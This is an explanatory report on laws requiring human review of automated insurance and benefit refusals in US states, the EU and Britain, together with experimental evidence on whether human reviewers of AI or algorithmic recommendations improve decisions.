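Dutch and German judges must check parts of a claim even when the defendant stays silent. Many American states similarly require health insurers to use a qualified person when refusing a patient's request on medical grounds, though software may approve requests by itself. Legislators passed these rules after the disputes over refusals at Cigna and UnitedHealth. European data protection law applies in any industry when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone.

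### Approval by software, refusal by a person

A California Assembly analysis of SB 1120 explains that the state already left decisions to refuse care on medical grounds to licensed professionals before the bill added rules on software. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* (2024). Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment.

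Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) allows algorithms to process and approve requests, but not to refuse care as medically unnecessary without human review. The bill passed 49–0 in the Senate and 94–0 in the House.

The asymmetry makes sense because insurers already have a financial reason to look for wrongful approvals, but not for wrongful refusals. Automatic approval also gets people treatment sooner.

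Five other states passed laws that follow the same idea with different wording: Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026), Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) and Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026). Indiana's law concerns "downcoding", in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed for.

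| State | Who must review | What the reviewer must do | What the insurer must disclose | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Decide by considering the patient's history and circumstances | Use of the software, in written policies; the responsible professional's name and phone number, to the treating doctor | 1 January 2025 |
| Washington | A licensed professional | The same as in California | The reviewer's credentials, with each refusal | 11 June 2026 |
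| Indiana | Any employee or contractor | Review the medical record before software cuts a payment on medical grounds | Use of AI to cut a claim or refuse a request | 1 July 2026 |
| Iowa | A professional in the same or a similar specialty | Sign specific reasons; consider the records on appeal | The reviewer's qualifications, to the treating doctor | 1 July 2026 for the limit on AI; 1 January 2027 for the reviewer rules |
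| Colorado | A competent licensed or regulated professional | Review and approve the refusal | Where AI is used and who reviews, to state agencies | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | A qualified person, with a clinical peer | The peer must "participate" | Nothing specific to AI | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | Someone who knows the condition or consults a specialist | Use independent medical judgment, unless relying on that specialist | Use of AI, to the regulator, doctors, patients and on a website | 1 January 2027 |

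*7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) also lists Alabama, whose law took effect on 1 October, and Illinois, whose law on downcoding starts in 2028. The list leaves out Indiana, so at least eight states passed such laws that year.

### Whether the reviewer must open the file

Cigna doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal they signed. California and Washington would prohibit this for any refusal their laws cover, even though a licensed professional signed it. The professional must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances, which is impossible without looking at the case.

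Colorado's law is weaker on this point. It requires the software to use the patient's own clinical information, but it does not specify what the professional must read before approving a refusal. An insurer could argue that reading a software-written summary counts as review. In Georgia, software may not "supersede the judgment" of the clinical peer. This protects doctors who disagree with the software but does not cover those who never form a view, since they have no judgment to supersede.

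Indiana's law is almost the reverse, since its reviewer needs no medical licence but must look at the record. A clerk might notice a test result that the software missed but is poorly placed to judge whether the treatment was necessary. The law also lets doctors appeal similar payment cuts in batches, so if one faulty rule has reduced 500 bills, a single well-argued appeal could deal with all of them. Doctors' offices face a similar review requirement and may not submit a claim prepared by software until a person has reviewed it.

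From 2027, Iowa will require the reviewing specialist to sign a statement giving specific reasons for a refusal, and the treating doctor can demand a consultation within seven business days of being told about it. Written reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be that a person has thought about a case, because a language model can now draft them in seconds and the specialist need only sign.

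Utah's law is the broadest in one respect, because it bars the reviewer from relying solely on recommendations "from any other source", whether an AI model, a fixed list or a colleague. Other laws depend more on the type of software. Colorado's rule on refusals applies only to the output of an "artificial intelligence system", and a court might not consider Cigna's list of approved diagnoses to be artificial intelligence. California and Georgia avoid this problem by also covering other software tools, and Indiana covers any automated process.

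Washington, Iowa and Utah apply their reviewer rules only to prior authorization, when a doctor asks for approval before treatment. Those rules would not have covered Nick van Terheyden, because he had already had his blood test when Cigna refused to pay for it. California's law also covers reviews after treatment.

The strictest and loosest wordings were both in bills that had not become law by July 2026. A Louisiana bill would have required a physician who had "personally reviewed the medical record" to sign each refusal. The Senate withdrew it in May, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). An Oklahoma bill, still pending in July, would require a qualified person to review each decision but would not require independent judgment, as Mondaq (2026) points out. A person could comply by agreeing with the software every time. By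 contrast, Arizona's 2025 law requires an "individual review" and "independent medical judgment" from a physician, Arcand (2025) reported in *A new law in this state bans automated insurance claim denials*.

Regulators could strengthen the wording by explaining what counts as adequate review, but California's has not yet done so. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats that only a competent professional may decide medical necessity, but it omits the phrase about reviewing and considering the patient's history. Most of its additional detail concerns discrimination, though it also reminds insurers that the department may inspect their software.

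### Property claims, employers' plans and Washington, D.C.

None of these laws would help a homeowner whose insurer had refused a food-spoilage claim. No state appears to have extended the rule to property or motor claims, although Florida considered it. The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have required a qualified person to make every decision to refuse or reduce a claim, after analysing the facts and the policy independently of any AI. A related bill, the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, also covered insurers generally. Mondaq reports that HB 527 died in committee in March 2026.

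The Hawaii State Legislature (2026) considered a bill on both medical refusals and property insurers' use of aerial images. Iowa's reviewer rules expressly exclude the medical coverage in car insurance.

Legislators probably began with health insurance because refusing a claim can endanger a patient and because medical licences already identify who is qualified to review one. No similar licence exists for judging factual questions such as whether a freezer thawed. Florida's bill shows that a legislature could still require independent analysis, but the legislature would need another way to define a competent reviewer.

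Federal law prevents states from regulating many health claims. Large employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, generally prevents states from regulating such plans as insurance, and Illinois expressly excludes them from its law. Cigna was managing an employer's plan when it refused van Terheyden's claim, so a state law might not have applied even if its wording had covered the case. The UnitedHealth customers had Medicare Advantage cover, and federal law had already defeated most of their state-law claims. Some of the patients whose cases made these state laws seem necessary may therefore gain nothing from them.

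The Trump administration wants to displace more state AI law. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order called for challenges to state laws that conflict with federal policy, and that the Justice Department set up a task force the next month to bring them. States have kept legislating, adopting 280 AI-related bills in 2026, up from 227 in all of 2025.

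An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. The health-insurance rules are also harder to override than most, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally leaves insurance regulation to the states unless Congress legislates on insurance specifically. Insurers would be unwise to assume that the rules due in January 2027 will be overridden.

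### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of someone's data and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. It applies whether the software is an advanced AI model or a simple list. It would have covered Michigan's averaging of wages, for example.

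Such decisions are prohibited in principle, but a company may make one if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Using health data requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

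The right to human intervention usually applies after the software has decided. An insurer that relies on the contract exception can refuse 1,000 claims automatically and provide human review only to customers who object. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. If the insurer's customers objected at the same rate, a person would review 50 of the 1,000 refusals.

But the insurer must first show that automation is "necessary". In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted this narrowly, saying that automation is not necessary if the company could reach the same goal by a less intrusive method. They accepted that human involvement may be impractical when there are a very large number of cases. An insurer would therefore have a stronger argument for automation after a storm that brings 10,000 claims in a week than when claim volumes are normal.

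The guidelines also deal with companies that add a person merely to avoid Article 22. Human oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This comes close to a legal definition of nominal review. The purpose of a review can also depend on who asks for it, since a company may want a reviewer to keep Article 22 from applying, while a claimant wants one because the article applies.

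Germany, one of Europe's largest insurance markets, resembles the United States in treating full payment and refusal differently. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act contains an exception for insurers, which allows an automated decision under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the customer's request. This fits the many pet claims that Allianz pays without involving an employee. A separate part of the section covers set fees for medical treatment and requires safeguards, including human intervention, when the insurer does not pay in full. For most other refusals or reduced payments, an insurer would have to find another exception or involve a person meaningfully.

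### SCHUFA's scores and Uber's reviewers

A company can also split a decision in two, with software producing a score and someone else acting on it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023. A German bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the general method but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision.

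The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank would almost always refuse a consumer loan if the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score was produced, and could get little explanation from the bank.

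Suppose an insurer buys fraud scores from a supplier and refuses almost every claim with a score above 80. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the supplier makes an automated decision about each claimant, although the case concerned only credit. The supplier would then need its own exception, and it could not easily rely on the one for contracts because it has no contract with the claimant.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. If the insurer departs from the score in 40% of cases, the supplier has a good argument that the insurer is making the decisions. If the insurer departs from it in only 1%, that argument is weak, though the reviewers could have examined every file and found the scores nearly always right. The court's test therefore concerns how much influence the score has and cannot establish whether the score or the reviewer was correct.

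The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers in April 2023, in a case about several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that software had flagged suspicious behaviour and that specialised employees had then investigated. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nothing showed that they had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

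The most important part of this ruling for small claims is that Uber had to provide the evidence. Uber knew what its employees had done, and it lost because it did not explain this well enough. In the Minnesota lawsuit, by contrast, UnitedHealth's customers spent months trying to obtain records of how employees worked, which a claimant with $200 at stake can't do. Such a claimant has a much better chance under a rule that makes the company prove its review was real.

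The drivers mainly won information about the decisions. This can be valuable in small claims, because the explanation may reveal a mistake. In February 2025, in another credit case, the Court of Justice held that a person affected by an automated decision can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that giving them a complicated formula is not enough.

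### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for certain "high-risk" uses of AI. These include assessing people's risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, but not handling property, motor or pet claims. An insurer could therefore automate every refusal of a food claim without the high-risk rules applying, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still cover refusals that affected customers seriously enough.

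Public benefits get more protection, because AI that a public authority uses to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits is high-risk. AI is also high-risk if it helps a court research facts or law or apply the law to a case, or if it plays a similar role in alternative dispute resolution whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. A drafting system for arbitrators like the American Arbitration Association's would probably qualify if a European body adopted it. Courts may argue that some tools, perhaps including parts of Frauke, perform only a narrow or preparatory task, which can exempt them from the high-risk category.

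The Act is not meant to cover simple software that only carries out rules written by people, so it could exclude a program like Michigan's despite the harm it did. The GDPR doesn't have this gap, because it refers to automated processing.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

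These requirements are better than requiring a signature because they concern whether a reviewer could act. But they don't require a person to approve each decision. Someone who monitors a benefits system and can halt it may satisfy Article 14, even if nobody reads individual refusals. Making reviewers aware of automation bias also may not prevent it, since a tired employee who knows about it may still accept the next recommendation.

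The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Claimants therefore have to rely on the GDPR and national law for longer. Benefit agencies and courts can use the extra time to test whether their overseers catch errors, but they are not required to start early.

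### More automation in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that generally allow automated decisions about people, provided the organisation tells them about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

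The Act also helps claimants by putting the main test into the statute. A decision counts as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, which could give companies certainty or allow weak review. A British insurer no longer has to show that automation was necessary before using it to refuse a food claim, but it must still provide a person when the customer asks.

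The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025. It would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the law that delayed the AI Act's duties. If the EU adopts it in that form, it will largely settle the argument over whether automation is necessary on ordinary days as well as when claims surge after a storm. Customers would keep their right to human intervention after an automated decision.

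The Commission's change has some merit. Under the present necessity test, an insurer has to argue about whether humans could handle its claims, which has little to do with whether its software is accurate. But the test also gives insurers a reason to keep people involved before a decision. Once it is gone, protection will depend more on customers objecting, and few people object over small sums.

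### One refused food claim under both designs

Suppose a power cut spoils AUD 250 worth of Laura's food, and the insurer's weather data omit her suburb. The software recommends refusing her claim. An employee reads in a summary that no storm affected the address and approves the refusal in ten seconds.

If Laura lived in Seattle, Washington's law would not apply, because hers is not a health claim. If the state extended the same rule to household insurance, a qualified person would have to consider her account and her circumstances before refusing the claim, without her having to complain. The reviewer might see a photo of the thawed freezer and a text message from the power company in the file. But the law would not require the reviewer to phone her, and a reviewer who trusted the weather data could read everything and still refuse.

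In Germany, the first question would be whether the employee's ten-second review counted as human involvement. The employee had not considered all the relevant data, so under the guidelines the refusal was probably still solely automated. The insurer could answer that the employee was trained, could have opened the file, and often did so in other cases. After the Uber ruling, the insurer would be wise to have records that prove this.

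The second question is whether losing AUD 250 is serious enough. Under the guidelines, a decision has legal effects if it affects someone's rights under a contract, which seems to cover a refused insurance claim. An insurer might reply that a refusal leaves the right intact because Laura can still sue for the money, which is technically correct but unconvincing for a sum nobody would sue over. If a court accepted this argument, Laura would have to show that the refusal affected her in a similarly significant way, which would be easier if she were poor. Whether a refusal was lawful could then depend on the customer's wealth.

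If Article 22 applies and the insurer relies on the contract, Laura can ask for an explanation. She learns that the system found no power cut in her suburb, and she sends the message from the power company. A person with authority to change the decision can then correct it within minutes. Her neighbours, who are affected by the same gap in the data, get nothing unless they also complain or the insurer looks for them.

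The American laws require a person to review every refusal they cover before it is issued, but don't let the claimant talk to that person. Under European law the claimant can give her side, though often a person reviews the decision only if she asks. For this error, Laura's message is more useful than another employee's signature, but the neighbours who would never complain need an automatic check. A better law would combine the two by requiring the insurer to tell the customer the provisional reason before refusing, give her a few days to answer, and have a person read any answer. If a storm led to 300 refusals and half of the customers replied, reviewing the replies at ten minutes each would take 25 hours.

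The laws differ in how they treat part payments. Suppose the software wrongly deducts an AUD 100 excess from Laura's claim. Colorado's rule covers a "denial", so an equivalent rule for household insurance might not cover the deduction. California's rule covers decisions that modify care, and Indiana's specifically covers reduced payments. Article 22 does not depend on what the insurer calls the decision, although it is harder to argue that losing AUD 100 is a significant effect.

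### Proving that someone reviewed the refusal

None of the seven states' review rules sets a minimum review time or requires a log of what the reviewer opened. Colorado requires audit logs from the AI system, but these could show what the software recommended without showing whether the doctor read the patient's file. Washington insurers must report the share of refusals made with the help of AI, according to the National Law Review. That share would show how common the software is, but not how carefully anyone reviewed the refusals.

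Logs like those suggested for the AI Arbitrator would be better evidence, though an insurer could meet any minimum reading time by leaving files open on a screen. That tactic would be less useful against planted cases with known answers, like those an insurer could use for food claims. If reviewers approve 45 of 50 planted wrongful refusals, a court should not call their review meaningful, however long it took. Pay and disciplinary records also matter, as in the UnitedHealth case.

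California's requirement to give the treating doctor the reviewer's name and direct telephone number may make it harder for insurers to refuse claims in bulk. One Cigna doctor reportedly refused about 60,000 claims in a month. If 1% of those refusals had led to a call, that doctor would have had to answer 600 calls, or around 30 every working day.

Even if reviewers caught few errors, a rule requiring human review of refusals could reduce wrongful ones by making it unprofitable to refuse small claims, as full reviews once did at Cigna. Suppose a doctor costs an insurer $180 an hour. Signing a refusal in 1.2 seconds costs 6 cents, so refusing almost any bill saves money. Reading the record for ten minutes costs $30. If the doctor then upholds 60% of the proposed refusals, the insurer does better to pay any bill under $50 than to contest it. The insurer would also pay small claims that it ought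 to refuse, and everyone's premiums would cover them.

Most of the laws are too recent to have produced results. Utah could provide some of the first useful figures, because insurers there must report each March how many requests they approved, refused and approved after appeal in the previous year. The figures for 2025 and 2026 cover the period before the new rule on independent judgment. Researchers should then get two years of figures under the rule, for 2027 and 2028, before the reporting requirement expires in July 2029.

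A fall in refusals would not show whether the rule works, because Utah is also changing its deadlines for decisions and insurers might approve more unnecessary treatment. A fall in successful appeals would not show it either, since patients may appeal less often. To test the rule, the state could draw 300 refusals at random from 2026 and another 300 from 2027, remove the dates and the insurers' conclusions, and pay independent doctors to decide each case from the full record. If 20% of refusals were wrong in both years but insurers refused a third fewer requests, the rule would have spared some patients a wrong refusal by making refusals more expensive. If neither the error rate nor the number of refusals changed, the rule would have added a signature without reducing wrong refusals.

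## Experiments on whether human review improves decisions

A law that requires a person to review a refusal is based on the assumption that the person will improve the decision. Whether this is true depends on whether reviewers notice the software's errors, whether their overrides are right more often than wrong, and whether a person and software together do better than either would alone.

Reviewers can be good at catching the software's errors but bad at leaving its correct decisions alone. In one row of the Allianz calculation, they caught half the errors but wrongly changed so many correct decisions that review did more harm than good. Such reviewers may still decide better with the software than without it, so the arrangement will look successful in a study that makes only that comparison.

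### Catching a wrong answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people checked a language model's answers. In the first, 192 people recruited online each got four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed the answers and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model got one of each person's four questions wrong.

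After these conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, which was much better than their own guesses. The model was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

The model gave 192 wrong answers, and participants ended up with the right one in 72 of those cases, a catch rate of 37.5%. That rate overstates how many errors participants caught on their own, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model's messages supported the right answer during the conversation. Participants were right 71% of the time overall, so they must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, or roughly 18%. By the formula used for Allianz's claims, reviewers with those two rates would reduce errors only if the software was wrong in more than about a third of cases. People would probably overrule more accurate software less often, but they would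 also have fewer errors to find.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the other group when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% versus 69%). This suggests showing claims reviewers the best case for paying alongside any recommendation to refuse.

The second experiment gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The model was again right 75% of the time, and the freelancers' final answers were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on whether they received an AI-written list of points to check. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among the later participants, who were offered a $15 bonus for each right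 answer.

The researchers suspect that participants found support for some detail in the answer and took it as support for the conclusion. Similarly, a claims reviewer who confirms that the policy number, date and address are correct may become more confident in a refusal based on incorrect weather data.

Ten other people researched the questions without AI and averaged 73%. The two best scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The two worst scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that the AI lowered people's scores, but it shows that checkers vary widely in accuracy.

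Both models are now years out of date. Many of the successful checkers in the first experiment spotted contradictions in GPT-3.5's answers, a method that would not work on a system whose answers are wrong but consistent.

Studies of judges have had different results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on the scores that some criminal courts use to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or offend again. They found at most modest effects on decisions and little sign that judges relied on the scores too much. Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores' influence on sentencing in Virginia fell over time.

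De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child-welfare hotline workers who decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to pursue. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that these workers were less likely to follow the software when it displayed a wrong estimate of risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Other experiments found the opposite. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Expertise does not fully protect reviewers either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

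One likely reason for the difference is what the reviewers knew. A judge sees the defendant and a hotline worker hears the caller, but Recchia's participants had little knowledge of their own to check the model's answer against. The form of the advice may also matter, because a recommendation with reasons looks like a finished decision, while a risk score leaves the decision to the reviewer. An employee who approves food claims from a summary is closer to Recchia's participants than to a judge.

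### Whether the overrides are right

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. It covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to release people before trial. The court saw the score only in randomly selected cases. Judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they did not make significantly fewer mistakes about who would offend again than judges who didn't see it.

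A later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the software's recommendations were wrong more often than unaided judges' decisions and were unnecessarily harsh on cash bail. This suggests that judges were not wasting good advice when they overrode the software in the other 30% of cases. Replacing the judge with the software would have made decisions in this court worse.

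The experiment covered 1,891 cases but may have involved only one judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write of "judges", but *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes an experiment with "a judge". If so, the result may depend as much on that person as on the score. Larger bodies of evidence exist but are weaker. An analysis of 22 observational studies found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk scores, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

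Reviewers also differ in ways that averages hide. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges who received cases at random. The judges had information the algorithm lacked, and some used it to beat the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges were much less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly.

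An insurer could make the same comparison cheaply by assigning similar claims to reviewers at random. If one reviewer's overrides are right 80% of the time and another's 40%, neither the department's overall override rate nor a general policy of encouraging or discouraging overrides is useful.

Overrides can also reduce or increase disparities between groups. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a study by Cheng and colleagues found a 20% gap in how often the system selected Black and white children for investigation, which child-welfare workers narrowed to 9%. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to set harsher bail than recommended when the defendant was Black. An organisation therefore has to check how its own overrides affect different groups.

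### A score chosen at random

Some decisions have no right answer to check an override against. Lee and colleagues therefore asked the narrower question of whether it matters which score an admissions officer at a selective American university happens to see.

Researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well but were trained on data from slightly different past years. Each model gave applicants a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers showed admissions officers one of the two scores at random and compared the outcomes.

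Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The effect also did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores, as it should have if officers were copying the number on the screen.

The researchers conclude that their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. Because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, a one-point effect would mean a quarter more admissions among those who happened to get the higher score. The experiment rules out mechanical deference, but it could have missed a fairly large arbitrary advantage.

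The result also has two possible explanations. Officers may have used the score but sensibly ignored small differences, or they may have given it little attention, in which case they would also have ignored a good warning. Lee and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The university used the score only to help officers direct their attention, never to admit or reject applicants automatically. Officers also had essays and recommendation letters. Claims software that proposes "refuse" to a reviewer with three minutes per file is a much stronger influence, so the admissions result is poor evidence that claims reviewers would resist it. The result better supports presenting the software's output as a signal and requiring reviewers to read the file.

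### Against the better of the two alone

The broadest comparison of people, machines and the two together is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It is already a little dated, since it combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain. They did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose between set options, as most claims reviewers do.

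The average effect matters less than whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

One experiment in the collection shows the split clearly, because it used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
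|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject also know when to distrust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is unlikely to know which of the AI's answers are wrong. If so, human reviewers are most useful where they could have done the job well themselves, which is also where the software saves least.

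Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Vendors that offer explanations as a safeguard should therefore have to show that the explanations help reviewers catch more errors.

Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and most came from artificial tasks, so it would be wrong to assume that the −0.23 figure applies everywhere. The split by whether the human or the automated system performs better alone is more useful. It fits earlier work by Green and Chen (2019), whose participants predicted crime more accurately with a risk score than without one, but still did significantly worse than the score alone.

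A newer experiment helps explain why. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, working paper, 2023, revised November 2025). The researchers judged the diagnoses against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

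The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-rays. A claims employee could similarly count one weather record as two reasons to refuse a claim if a summary lists "no storm at this address" in one part and "possible fraud: no matching event" in another.

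The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. This supports exception routing, but insurers seem to have overlooked a risk in showing reviewers the software's recommendation. Routing by confidence sends people the claims the software is least certain about, and seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists' decisions worse when the AI was uncertain. An insurer might get better decisions on doubtful claims by hiding the recommendation from the reviewer.

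### Two professionals, one file

These comparisons need a standard for the right answer, and professionals often disagree about what it is. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues call this kind of disagreement "noise". A noise audit measures it by giving the same files to several professionals who work separately. If one adjuster values the contents of a freezer at AUD 200 and another at AUD 300, the gap is 40% of their average. An insurer should audit its adjusters separately from its underwriters, who price policies, because agreement on one task does not imply agreement on the other.

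Noise can make a second review look more useful than it is. Suppose two reviewers each get 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 18% of files. If the second reviewer's decision always stands, 18% of decisions will change, half of them for the worse, and the error rate will stay at 10%. Part of any reversal rate may therefore reflect only the change of reviewer.

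Courts provide some of the best evidence that human decisions vary in this way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges' decisions, even though they received cases at random. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct nearly as often as those with a 48% risk.

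Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges instead of predicting crime directly. In simulations, the model reduced crime more than the judges did, probably mainly because it applied their usual reasoning every time. This strongly supports automation where people have the right general idea but apply it unevenly. Greater consistency does not correct a shared mistake, such as Michigan's faulty rule.

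### The thousandth case

An employee who reviews 140 claims a day will have seen nearly 3,000 within a month. Most experiments reveal little about how that person will behave at that point. Wang and Baiocchi found 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they get used to the software.

The two researchers did not measure that change, but they define several effects that a trial should separate. The immediate effect is what happens when someone first gets the software's help. The habituation effect is the further change from having had that help all along, and together the two make up the total effect. The skilling effect is the difference in performance between someone who has lost the software after getting used to it and someone who never had it.

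Suppose claims staff make the right decision 90% of the time without software and 94% in their first week with it. After six months they have stopped opening the files, and they are right 91% of the time. The immediate effect is a gain of four points, but habituation removes three, leaving a total gain of one. A one-week trial would have measured only the four-point gain. If the system then goes offline and the staff are right only 87% of the time on their own, the skilling effect is a loss of three points from the original 90%.

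As people get used to software, they may become careless, but they may also tire of false warnings and ignore good ones, or learn when to trust the software. Virginia's judges relied on risk scores less over time, so an insurer can't assume that its reviewers will defer to software more as they get used to it.

In many trials, each person sees the software's advice in some cases but not in others. This design saves money, but what people learn from the assisted cases can affect their decisions in the unassisted ones and bias the comparison. The bail trial used this design. Its analysts found no such spillover but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people use the software throughout, others never use it, and the rest start or stop on staggered dates.

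### When review helps

The strongest evidence across these studies is that human review improves decisions when the reviewer has relevant information the software lacks. Clinical history helped radiologists, although AI predictions did not, and the better judges made good use of facts from the case file. For claims, this suggests that phoning the customer is more useful than rereading the summary. The reviewer also needs to recognise which facts matter, which some judges failed to do when they overreacted to an out-of-state address.

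Reviewers need time, but time alone doesn't improve their decisions much. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of error the AI tended to make. Recchia's freelancers had 20 minutes for a single question and still did no better than the model. Extra time probably helps only if the reviewer has independent evidence and knows where to look.

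The case for giving reviewers authority to disagree is partly logical, since a reviewer who cannot change a decision cannot improve it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding a decision should not hurt a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput. But none of the main experiments here compared reviewers with more and less authority, so they don't show how much authority improves decisions. The hotline workers needed a supervisor's permission and still resisted bad scores, which suggests that a moderate obstacle doesn't always stop reviewers from disagreeing.

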